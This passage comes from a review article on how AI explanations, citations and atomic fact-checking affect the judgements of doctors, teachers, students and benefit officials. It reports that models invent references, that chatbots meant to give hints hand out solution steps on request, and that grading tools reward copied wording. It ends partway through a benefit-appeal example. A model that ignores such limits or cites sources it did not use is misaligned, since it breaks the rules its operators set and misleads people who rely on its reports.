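In the skin study, half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first. The two groups were about equally accurate once they had judged the photographs both with and without AI. But more participants were deferential when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher.

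*From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of clinicians working with a language model, also found little difference in average performance between having the model give the first opinion and having it give the second. Clinicians scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that was not significant. They scored 75% with conventional resources. Spitzer and colleagues cite older research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors saw them before forming a first idea, but had little effect if they saw them afterwards.

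Early advice seems to have more influence, which helps when the advice is right and does harm when it is wrong. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that the skin study's researchers suggest users commit to a diagnosis first, then treat the AI's suggestion as another possibility. This is sensible for a suspicious mole, where a mistake could be fatal. For routine questions, a busy clinic might decide that the extra step isn't worth it, especially if the system is very accurate.

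### Why the results differ

Knowledge of the particular task protects a reader more than a medical qualification does. The radiologists in Spitzer's study were reading the kind of scans they read at work. The doctors in the chest X-ray study had medical training but did not specialize in reading X-rays, and the text explanations misled them.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a study by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped less experienced clinicians most and gave experts no significant benefit. But bad advice can mislead experts too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that were sometimes wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of the least experienced readers from about 80% to 20%, and that of the most experienced from 82%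 to 46%. The experiment did not vary the explanation, so it shows only how strongly the advice can influence readers.

The effect of a wrong suggestion on accuracy also depends on how many answers are possible. When there are only two, anyone who rejects a wrong suggestion gets the right answer. With dozens of possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject a wrong suggestion and still be wrong, so the score may not reflect the doctor's good judgement. It may also not reflect the bad judgement of a doctor who accepts a wrong suggestion but would have been wrong without the AI.

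The accuracy of the advice may matter most. In several of these experiments, the AI did better alone than people did with its help. GPT-4 outperformed every group of radiologists. The skin classifier was right 83% of the time, compared with 76% for the lay people who used it, and the ultrasound model's average error was 9.4 days. Explanations could therefore have raised people's scores just by making them follow the AI's advice more often.

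The sepsis study is more informative in this respect because its model was worse than the physicians. Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it, so they must have used some judgement of their own. No comparable experiment has tested written explanations from a language model that is usually wrong, but one would be a good way to find out whether explanations help doctors notice errors.

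### How much does the age of the models matter?

All the language models in these experiments are now old. Spitzer and colleagues used a preview version of GPT-4 from February 2024, although they ran the trial in late 2025. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4V, and Yu and colleagues used o1. Kayser and colleagues trained their own model on radiologists' reports.

Current models would make fewer mistakes on many of these cases, so the overall gains and losses are out of date. Step-by-step prompting may also improve a model's accuracy less if the model already reasons before it answers. If so, repeating the radiology trial today would make it much easier to separate the effect of better explanations from the effect of better advice.

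Readers' reactions are less likely to be out of date. Lay people have no more medical knowledge for checking explanations than they had in 2024, and newer models probably write more convincingly. If people responded as they did in the skin study to an AI that was right 95% of the time, written explanations would raise their accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 7.4 for the prediction alone. In the 5% of cases where the AI was wrong, the explanations would still do more harm than the prediction alone, even though the average would look like a strong argument for them.

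Clinicians may also lack the time to read longer reasoning. The radiologists in Spitzer's study read chains of thought about 190 words long. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), the researchers did not show a newer system's reasoning to primary care physicians, largely because it was too long to review before seeing the patient. They also doubted that it would improve the physicians' diagnoses, but did not test this.

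## Can sources and claim-by-claim checks take the place of an explanation?

A doctor who can check that an answer is right may not need to know how the model produced it. The family doctor who asked about ibuprofen can open a guideline on prescribing in kidney disease and read that the drug is risky for this patient. Even if the model responded only to the patient's age, the advice is right, and the doctor can check next week's advice the same way. *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let people verify the advice. This argument applies to single answers, so it doesn't help an inspector who audits the whole system.

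Participants who checked facts with an AI system in *Show me the evidence* (2026) overwhelmingly named the underlying evidence as their most useful source of information, whether or not the system's advice was correct and whether or not they also saw a written explanation. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more, while those who trusted it less relied more on the evidence. These findings describe what participants said they used and don't measure how well they judged the facts.

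A list of sources is only a start. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (Peng and Feng, 2026) separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. Suppose a model recommends up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day instead of ibuprofen, and cites a prescribing guideline. The guideline might be invented, or it might be real but discuss only ibuprofen. It might also give 4 grams as the usual adult maximum, but this patient weighs 42 kilograms and may need a lower limit.

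### Invented references

Models often invent references when they write them from memory. In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked each of three models for ten references on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, 2026). They switched off web search and told the models not to make anything up. Of the 300 references, 85 (28%) did not exist. The share was 8% for DeepSeek-V3, 27% for GPT-5.3 and 50% for Grok-4.

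Chatbots in ordinary use can do much better. Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, put six common questions about surgery to nine chatbots in August 2025. Five of them, including Grok 4, invented no references. Web search probably explains much of the difference from Grok 4's 50%, although the questions were also easier. The older Grok 3 did worst, inventing 34% of its references, but it gave only about 29.

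Search doesn't fully solve the problem. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, asked the model 70 questions about orthopaedic guidelines five times each, with search available. They classed 7% of the 2,736 references as invented, but they counted any study missing from PubMed, a large index of medical research, so some of these may exist. Only 49% of the references were correct in every detail, and only 8% of the responses had a completely correct list. Identifiers were occasionally off by just one or a few digits, which can still send a reader to the wrong paper.

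### Real sources that don't support the claim

Even when the source exists, it may not support the claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested three models on unsolved biomedical research questions. Two language models, one of which was among the three tested, checked the citations. Most of the cited papers were real, but one checker judged that 11% of them did not support the claim, and the other judged that 16% did not. Many others supported only part of it. The checkers read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed support elsewhere in the papers.

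Results for patient information are better. In *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, Ekenci and Altan (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.6 Luna 61 questions in August 2026 and requested references after each answer. They judged that 86% of the sources fully supported the claims and 2.6% did not support them at all. Four of the 61 answers were still clinically misleading, including one that overstated the role of radiotherapy.

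ChatGPT gave these references only when asked, after it had answered, so they may not have contributed to the answers. This can happen even when a system fetches documents first. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes work by van Dort and Heuss, who looked inside such a system and found that its decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. A citation can therefore be unfaithful, as a rationale can, though it may still help a doctor check the statement.

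A stricter test is whether a reader could confirm each claim on the spot. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered 222 invented clinical questions using four US guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A program checked that the quotations were exact, and a language model judged whether each quotation supported its claim without any other context.

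| Share of claims | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an exact quotation | 99.1% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 56.5% |
| Quotation supported at least part of the claim | 98.9% | 98.3% | 97.7% | 47.0% |
| Quotation supported the whole claim | 78.3% | 75.6% | 37.1% | 24.9% |
| Whole claim supported after a search for better quotations | 92.8% | 92.7% | 85.1% | 38.6% |

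GPT-5 mini had the best result of the 14 models for whole claims. The larger models rarely misquoted, but they often quoted too little. For example, a model might claim that ramipril lowers blood pressure and is unsafe in pregnancy, then quote a sentence that mentions only blood pressure. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, they found full support for 85% of Claude Opus 5's claims, but a doctor who read only the model's own quotations could not have confirmed them.

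Ekenci and Altan's figure of 86% is much higher than the 37% for Claude Opus 5 partly because they compared claims with whole sources. A long web page is more likely than a single sentence to contain support for a claim, but it also takes longer to check.

The rate of unsupported content is also higher when researchers count whole answers instead of single claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* cites a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. If 10% of statements lack support, errors are independent, and each answer contains seven statements, about half of answers will contain at least one unsupported statement (1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%).

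### Checking one claim at a time

Atomic fact-checking breaks an answer into its smallest self-contained claims and checks each one against trusted documents. Vladika, Domres and colleagues developed a version for medicine and tested it mainly on cancer treatment (*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, 2026).

The same procedure could check an answer about the patient with knee pain. Suppose the model writes that she has reduced kidney function, that ibuprofen can reduce blood flow through the kidneys, and, incorrectly, that she can safely take up to 6 grams of paracetamol a day instead.

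1. **Answer.** The system fetches seven passages from its guidelines and writes the answer from them.
2. **Split.** It separates the answer into three claims, about her kidneys, the effect of ibuprofen and the dose of paracetamol.
3. **Judge.** It fetches seven new passages for each claim, and a language model labels the claim true or false. It can confirm the claim about her kidneys from the doctor's question, since no guideline mentions this patient. The claim about ibuprofen passes. The claim about paracetamol fails because the guideline gives a maximum of 4 grams.
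4. **Correct.** It changes 6 grams to 4 and checks the claim again, for up to three rounds.
5. **Reassemble.** It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected dose.

The system can then link each claim to the guideline passage that fits it best. In Vladika and colleagues' test, it ranked the right passage first 75% of the time and in its top three 92% of the time.

The researchers used GPT-4o for every step and had people with medical training check the results on four sets of questions. The researchers had chosen the system's settings using the first set, so the other three are a fairer test.

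| | Prostate cancer (used for tuning) | Prostate and breast cancer | Real tumour board cases | Neurology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 60 | 40 | 65 |
| False claims caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged claims that were really false | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
| Hallucinations caught | 50% | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

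(A tumour board is a meeting of specialists who decide on a cancer patient's treatment.)

The 80% hallucination detection rate in the paper's abstract is for MedGemma, a medical model from Google, on the questions used for tuning. The rate for GPT-4o was much lower. Both percentages are based on a handful of cases, because hallucinations made up about 2% of claims or fewer. The figures for all false claims are more reliable, and they show that the check missed about half of those claims outside the tuning set.

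The tumour board answers improved most often even though the check caught fewer than half of their false claims. Each answer contained about 13 claims, compared with seven to nine in the other sets, so there was more to correct. This was also the only set in which the system turned some true claims into false ones, which happened to 17% of the true claims it had wrongly flagged.

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its own answer is simpler than atomic fact-checking and sometimes corrects answers better. On a separate benchmark of adherence to medical guidelines, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5, while self-criticism raised it to 28.3. For a small Llama model, fact-checking did better, scoring 24.6 compared with 21.0. With a strong model, the main advantage of checking claims one by one may therefore be that the reader gets a source for each claim. Fact-checking also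 processes about ten times as much text as writing the original answer, which makes it slower and more expensive.

The errors that remain after a check could be harder to notice. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false and the system finds and corrects five. The reader sees 100 claims that have all passed a check, five of them false. Whether this is safer than 100 unchecked claims with 10 errors depends on how much less carefully people read text they believe has been checked.

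### Do linked sources earn trust or improve decisions?

Clinicians trust language model recommendations much more when atomic fact-checking lets them see the claims and sources separately. In *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of trust in cancer treatment recommendations. Atomic fact-checking raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. It raised the average rating by 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for traditional ways of making a system transparent.

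The trial's abstract does not report whether clinicians chose better treatments, rejected wrong recommendations or opened the guidelines. If trust rose as much for wrong recommendations as for correct ones, the method could do harm, particularly if it misses about half of false claims. Independent trials would be valuable because six of the trial's 11 authors had worked on Vladika and colleagues' study of the method.

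*Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026) also reports good results for linked sources. Thirty urologists compared ordinary ChatGPT with UroBot, a chatbot that fetches urology guidelines and shows a preview of the cited text beside each answer. Over ten cancer cases, they rated UroBot's recommendations correct 73% of the time, compared with 50% for ChatGPT. They could verify UroBot's sources 84% of the time, compared with 35% for ChatGPT. Of ChatGPT's citations, 28% were outdated or did not exist, and 83% did not point to a specific section.

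UroBot was a better tool for these urologists, but the comparison can't show how much the visible sources contributed, because UroBot also gave better answers, which urologists would trust more even without references. A fairer test would show the same UroBot answers with and without sources. Like Adams and colleagues' results, these are ratings of the system's output and don't measure the doctors' own decisions.

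### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues did measure physicians' decisions. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer, rated whether each cited passage supported it, and could then change their own answer.

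Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most physician raters thought at least one cited passage supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Trusting answers that seemed to have support was therefore sensible on average, but dangerous when CORA was wrong and a citation still seemed to support it.

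| | Physician saw support in a citation | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians abandoned 15 of 23 right answers when a citation seemed to support CORA's mistake, but only 2 of 25 when none did. They also abandoned six right answers on which CORA had agreed with them. Chanda and colleagues believe that physicians often missed the difference between a passage about the right disease and drug and one that establishes that the answer is correct. These physicians were shown passages with highlighted text and had to rate every one. Many would probably check less carefully in a busy clinic.

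The study doesn't prove that the citations caused physicians to give up right answers, because the researchers recorded what each physician thought of the citations rather than randomly assigning supportive and unsupportive ones. A physician who was already unsure might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to change the answer. The groups are also small, so the 34.8% could plausibly be anything from 17% to 53%, although even 53% is well below 92%.

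The study also cannot show how much citations contributed to the overall gain, because every physician saw them and there was no comparison with CORA's answer alone. Some physicians might have corrected mistakes just by looking at the question again. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supporting passages, passages only on the same topic, contradictory passages or no passages. They also cite an earlier study in which citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the researchers had picked them at random.

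### Where checking falls short

Some answers are judgements that no single passage can confirm. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, had three models judge whether flaws in 97 clinical trials might have biased the results. When the judgements were reduced to two categories, the models agreed with expert reviewers 90% to 98% of the time. Yet GPT-5, one of the three, found support in the trial reports for only 60% to 65% of the models' judgements and reasons, including its own.

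Part of that gap may be due to the search, which gave the checking model only five passages for each item. But judging a trial often means noticing what its report leaves out, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, and there is no passage to quote for an omission. A claim-by-claim check would therefore have flagged many sound judgements. The models also often misjudged how severe a problem was, with exact agreement of only 42% to 71%.

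Treatment decisions also require a judgement about the patient's priorities. The woman with knee pain can check a guideline for how risky a drug is for her kidneys, but not for how much risk she would accept to walk without pain.

Evidence may also be missing from the collection. CORA's search found enough material for only 45.5% of the 4,855 questions in its main benchmark, and the physicians saw only questions from that group. A claim that no passage addresses could still be true. Vladika and colleagues' system labels claims only as true or false, so when it finds no evidence, it must either accept the claim or change one that may be right. Liang and colleagues' check has separate labels for claims that the text contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention, which would be more useful to a doctor.

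Omissions are even harder to catch, because these systems check only what the answer states. If an answer gives the usual adult dose of paracetamol without mentioning that the patient weighs 42 kilograms, every claim can pass even though the advice is unsuitable, so the doctor has to notice what is missing.

Checking also takes time. The answers in Vladika and colleagues' study contained a median of seven claims. At half a minute per claim, a doctor would need three and a half minutes to check one answer. Rahdari and colleagues watched clinicians skim most responses. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking is too much work, people may treat citations as a reason not to check.

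Patients and other lay people face further obstacles. Paywalls may be less of an obstacle than expected, since Sidhu and colleagues found that 83% to 100% of references were free to read, depending on the chatbot. But a patient who can open a specialist guideline may not understand it, or may not realise that a passage applies only to people with healthy kidneys. Peng and Feng argue that institutions should organise the evidence so that people with little time or medical knowledge don't have to do most of the checking. They have not yet tested their proposals.

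## What do teachers and students need, and what has been tested with them?

Suppose a student solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 multiplies the x by 3 but not the 4, writes 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, and gets x = 9 instead of 17. A language model gives the work 1 out of 3.

The teacher needs an explanation of the mark the model gave. It might show that the marking scheme gives one mark for expanding the bracket, one for collecting the terms and one for the answer, and that the student earned only the mark for collecting the terms. The teacher can check this against the student's working, change the mark if it is wrong, and defend it if a parent complains. The explanation can be correct under the marking scheme even if it doesn't describe how the model arrived at the mark.

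The student needs an explanation of the algebra. "Bracket not expanded correctly" justifies the lost mark, but a student who doesn't know how to expand a bracket can't act on it. More useful feedback would be "The 3 multiplies everything inside the bracket, so what happens to the 4?", with a chance to try again.

If the student asks for help before finishing, the explanation is the teaching, and it can give away too much. A worked solution that ends in x = 17 is clear, accurate and easy to check, but it leaves the student nothing to do. A tutor could instead suggest putting the student's answer, 9, back into the equation. The left side comes to 15 and the right side to 23, and the student has to work out why they differ.

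### Useful comments, unreliable marks

Teachers who have tried automated marking tend to value the comments more than the marks. *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 19 teachers in Washington state used an AI grading platform with their own classes. The platform marked some students out of 20 on a marine biology teacher's 10-point assessment. Another teacher complained that it took off points for things that weren't in the rubric (the marking criteria). But teachers often praised the written comments as specific and clear, and treated them as a first draft.

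The comments weren't always good either. Thirteen teachers returned a survey, in which 57% said the comments were clear and actionable, 24% called them vague or unhelpful, and 18% called them incorrect or misleading. These teachers had volunteered, so others might be harder to please. Still, it makes sense to be stricter about marks than about comments, because a teacher can delete one bad comment and keep the rest, while a mark is a single number that goes on the student's record.

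Comments are easier to check when they point to the sentence they are about. *Exploring LLM-Generated Feedback for Economics Essays* (Lu, Mahesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool built for an introductory course at the University of Michigan. For each rubric item, GPT-4o picked out the relevant sentences in an essay, judged whether they met the item, and wrote a comment. Teaching assistants saw all of this beside the text.

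One student had written that fish are not a "rival" good (one that leaves less for others when somebody uses it). The assistant's comment was "Fish is rival instead of non-rival". The model's comment added that tuna is finite, so one person's consumption reduces what is available to others, which explains the economics to the student. For the assistant, the highlighted sentence and the verdict on the rubric item explain the judgement.

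The model also confused "demand" with "quantity demanded" and rejected correct statements that didn't use the rubric's wording. The five assistants said that such mistakes were easy to correct, especially with the highlights. However, they had already graded the same essays, so they knew what to look for. The study also collected their opinions instead of counting the mistakes they missed.

More explanation also gives teachers more to read. In *The X-AIssessment Assistant*, Keulemans, Meller and colleagues showed seven Belgian teaching assistants a prototype that gave written reasons for each mark, links to course materials, a graph of the model's confidence, and a report on how closely its marks had matched human ones. Four worried about the workload, and one said that the tool wouldn't save time because "you need to read a lot more".

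Three of the seven assistants did expect to save time on criteria such as language and referencing style. One said of these marks, "You can almost blindly accept it." Yet the prototype's report showed that the model agreed with human markers less on language than on content, and the assistants kept their view even after the researchers pointed this out.

People may distrust automated marks partly because the marks are labelled as automated. In *Human or AI?* (2025), teachers saw three anonymous marks for each of ten pieces of student work and chose the one they agreed with most. The teaching assistant's mark was the most popular for six pieces and the AI's for four. These preferences don't show which marks were right.

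### Do explanations help teachers catch wrong marks?

Few studies have measured whether teachers catch wrong marks, and most of the others rely on ratings or interviews with small groups. The best comparison of advice with and without explanations, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), tested a simpler judgement than marking. Its participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise had to include what the student did well and credit effort, so "good job" wasn't enough.

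Participants judged 20 items in each of five conditions: no help, GPT-4's verdict alone, and the verdict with written reasons, with highlighting, or with both. The verdict was right for 16 of the 20 items.

| Trained tutors | No AI | Verdict alone | With written reasons | With highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right overall | 69.6% | 70.3% | 72.6% | 70.7% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% | 65.4% |
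| Wrong when the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% | 20.2% |
| Seconds per item | 6.7 | 5.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 |

As with the lay people in the skin cancer study, written reasons made people follow the AI's verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong. The overall effect on accuracy was too small to be statistically significant, and tutors spent over 70% longer on each item than with the verdict alone. Highlighting took as long and had no significant effect on reliance. People without tutor training followed the AI more than the tutors did and were slightly more accurate, but neither group matched the AI's own accuracy of 80%.

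These percentages are rough because each condition had only four wrong verdicts. The researchers also made sure that the AI was right on the first five items in each condition, which may have made people trust it too much later. A teacher marking an essay also has more information to work with than a tutor judging a line of praise.

*Smarter Together* (Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim, 2026) tested explanations of actual marks. Its system divides the marking of primary school mathematics among several agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions. One finds the relevant marking guidelines, another writes a rubric, two mark the answer independently, and a fifth settles disagreements. The system also labels its confidence as high or low.

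In one example, a student correctly works out that two people's monthly savings differ by 100 but leaves out the dollar sign, and gets 3 marks out of 4. The system can give a staged explanation, which shows the rubric and goes through the four steps one by one, with the mark and the evidence for each. Or it can give a summary of a few lines, explaining that the working is right but the unit is missing.

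Fourteen teachers worked through 32 answers, including some that the AI had marked wrongly. They could mark an answer themselves, or look at the AI's mark and keep or change it.

| | Staged, high confidence | Staged, low confidence | Summary, high confidence | Summary, low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's mark, out of all answers | 84% | 48% | 73% | 38% |
| Changed the AI's mark when it was wrong | 57% | 62% | 64% | 69% |
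| Kept the AI's mark when it was right | 95% | 86% | 87% | 64% |

(The last two rows cover only the answers for which teachers looked at the AI's mark.)

Even in the best case, teachers left nearly a third of the AI's wrong marks unchanged. Staged explanations made them keep more marks, both correct and wrong. One teacher reasoned that the AI was using the correct rubric, so its mark was probably correct too.

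Staged explanations may still be the better choice. Suppose 16 out of 100 high-confidence marks are wrong, the same as the system's overall error rate on four-mark questions. Suppose also that changing a wrong mark always corrects it and changing a right mark always makes it wrong. With staged explanations, teachers would correct about 9 marks and spoil about 4, leaving 11 errors. With summaries, they would correct about 10 and spoil about 11, leaving 17 errors, one more than if nobody had checked.

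The teachers nevertheless rated the summaries slightly higher for trust and ease of understanding. Staged explanations had another advantage. One teacher said, "If a parent appeals, I can point exactly where the mark came from." That alone can make an explanation worth having, if the mark is right.

Every mark in this study came with an explanation, so the results can't show whether either kind is better than none. The teachers all worked for Geniebook, the education company that funded the study and employs two of its three authors.

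A much larger experiment suggests that teachers can leave a wrong mark in place even when the evidence against it is plain. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. The list showed four right answers for some teachers, so the fair mark was 8, and only one for the others, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to either a colleague or an AI system.

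When the suggested mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair mark if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's, and 1.6 points away if it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, this gap was 22% larger with the AI label. When the 5 was too generous, the label made no significant difference. A teacher's review may therefore protect students less than the school expects when an AI has marked them too harshly.

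This experiment didn't vary the explanation. But the list was clearer than most explanations would be, because anyone could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers. Real essays rarely come with such a list, and the teachers who mark them are often tired and short of time.

The same researchers, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), have registered an experiment that would test explanations directly, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*. They planned to have about 1,500 teachers grade short pieces of student work. Some teachers would see no suggested mark, some would see a suggested mark, and some would see the same mark with a one-sentence reason and a little context. Some suggestions would be wrong, so the results could show whether a reason helps teachers tell good suggestions from bad ones. The survey was due to finish in November 2025, but the registry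 lists no results, and no paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### What students make of an explained mark

University students say they want to know the reasons for a mark. In *From black box to pedagogical partner*, Kara and Yıldırım (2026) followed 47 students for seven weeks as they used a language model that marked their work and commented on it. Clear explanations were decisive for the students' trust because they helped students understand the marks. Students also came to see the system as impartial and felt free to try repeatedly without anyone judging them.

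Over the seven weeks, the students moved from frequent trial and error to a more efficient and strategic approach. The researchers take this as a sign that students were absorbing the marking criteria, but they may instead have been learning what the system rewards. In *Automated Grading with AI?*, Mühlhoff and Quägwer (2026) tested two widely used grading tools and found that they could give identical work different marks. The tools also tended to give higher marks for copying their suggested wording than for an independent revision with the same content.

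No study seems to have compared students who received explanations with students who received the same marks without them, so it is unclear how much of the students' trust came from the explanations. It is also unclear whether explanations help students notice when a mark is wrong.

Some school students in the Washington pilot were confused when a positive comment came with a low score, and asked whether the grade was accurate, according to their English teacher. Comparing the comment with the score is a useful check that requires little knowledge of the subject. When a science teacher asked students whether an AI could grade all their work, they all said no because they wanted the teacher to see their jokes and emotions, a need that no explanation of a mark would meet.

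Feedback also has to lead to better work. In the same pilot, an average of only 8.7% of students resubmitted an assignment, though not every teacher allowed it. IZA's *can ai match human educators*, a summary from a labour economics institute, describes a better test. Undergraduates received feedback from human graders, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and researchers compared their performance on the next assignment. Neither the students nor the instructors knew the source of the feedback. GPT-4's feedback was comparable to that of the human instructors, but its grading was inconsistent. Both models are now old, but the design is worth copying because it measures what students can do with the feedback, whether or not they like it.

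### When the explanation does the student's thinking

AI often raises students' scores while they are using it, so trials of tutoring need to test students again without it. In a 2025 experiment by Bastani and colleagues, about 1,000 high school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with unrestricted access did 48% better in practice than those with no access, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam.

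Another group in that experiment used a version that gave support based on advice from teachers. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that these safeguards reduced the harm on the exam, but that this doesn't mean the students learned more than they would have without AI.

The timing of a full answer may matter as much as its content. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave 354 US adults fraction problems. Those with an AI assistant could type "answer?" and get the solution at once. On later problems without help, they did worse and were less persistent than those who had worked without AI. The group without AI had also seen correct solutions, but only after submitting a wrong answer.

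A smaller study of data science students is consistent with this. In *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (2026), students practised by writing hints for other people's incorrect programs. Those who had AI help from the start averaged 4.75 on the final test, compared with 5.67 for those who got help later and 5.70 for those who had none. The figures cover only 55 students, whom the researchers selected so that the groups had similar scores beforehand. Many others had dropped out before the final test, so the result is only suggestive.

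Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, tested AI help over a longer period, in a university course on mathematical proofs. They randomly assigned 153 students to get earlier or later access to two tools. One was a chatbot instructed to offer hints and avoid complete answers. The other commented on a proof only after the student submitted an attempt.

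While only the early group had access to AI, its homework scores were 2.56 points higher than the late group's, after adjustment for earlier homework. On the next exam, which students took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the late group 71.5. After adjustment for earlier exam results, the effect of early access plausibly ranged from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7. A large benefit to exam scores is therefore unlikely, and a teacher who looked only at the homework would have got the wrong impression.

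Later, when everyone had both tools, students tended to score about 3 points lower on the exam for every 100 extra messages they sent to the chatbot. Use of the feedback tool was not associated with lower scores. Chen and colleagues suspect that students were letting the chatbot do their reasoning, and they recommend against using an open-ended chatbot as a tutor. But the students chose how much to use each tool, and those with less confidence in their ability used both more. The researchers adjusted for confidence and earlier exam scores, but these may not capture everything that makes a struggling student ask for help.

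The most direct comparison of hints with full answers found little difference in learning. In a 2026 experiment by Bassner and colleagues, students did a 90-minute programming exercise with an AI tutor that gave hints, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or without AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither gained significantly more knowledge or understood code significantly better. One exercise may be too short for a difference to show.

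An instruction to give only hints is also easy to get around. In one conversation from the proofs course, the chatbot began with guiding questions. The student replied, "I don't know, tell me," and the chatbot gave the next step. When the student typed "Tell me the answer," it gave the step after that. A student who keeps asking can get a full solution without doing any of the reasoning.

A hint also has to address the student's actual mistake. Another student in the course was counting five-card hands with exactly two jacks. The student's method gives 84,480 hands instead of the correct 103,776 because it leaves out hands in which two or three of the other cards have the same rank. The chatbot suggested that the method counted some hands more than once. That hint would send the student looking for extra hands instead of missing ones, and an already confused student is unlikely to notice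 the problem. The correct full solution would have been more helpful.

Too little help can also leave students stuck, while too much lets them skip the thinking that would have taught them something. Koedinger and Aleven called this the assistance dilemma in 2007. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, human tutors supervised an AI tutor and approved the vast majority of its messages. One tutor described overriding it when students became frustrated and lost interest in the question. The AI-supported help showed a benefit only when students moved on to a new problem, so a test on the original problem would have missed it.

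*AI to Learn 2.0* (2026) describes a trial in which physics undergraduates learned more from an AI tutor designed for particular lessons than from an active-learning class, at least on a test taken immediately afterwards. Because the trial compared the tutor with a class, not with a tutor that gave answers, it can't show whether giving hints instead made the difference.

For the student who got x = 9, these trials support asking for an attempt first, then pointing to the bracket, and showing the full solution only after another try. They give little guidance on how many hints to offer before the full solution. A human tutor can often tell from a student's face when to stop hinting, but a chatbot has only the student's messages, and "I don't know" could mean the student is stuck or hasn't tried.

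## What do officials and the people they decide about need, and what has been tested with them?

Some officials use language models when deciding cases, such as whether a person gets a food benefit or how long a child welfare agency stays involved with a family. Others use them to advise on policy by summarising research, sorting replies to a public consultation or drafting rules. Someone who loses a benefit needs to know which rule the office applied and to which facts, because an appeal has to dispute one or the other. A policy analyst needs to trace each claim in a summary to its source and find out what the summary left out.

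### One stopped benefit

In June 2020, San Diego County told a man who lived alone that it would stop his payments from CalFresh, California's version of the US food benefit SNAP. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) reproduce the record of his appeal in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*. In their reconstruction of the county's notice, the only reason given was that his gross income exceeded the limit for a household of one.

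At the hearing, the county explained how it had reached that conclusion.

| | Monthly amount |
|---|---|
| Wages (14 hours a week at $12 an hour) | $728.11 |
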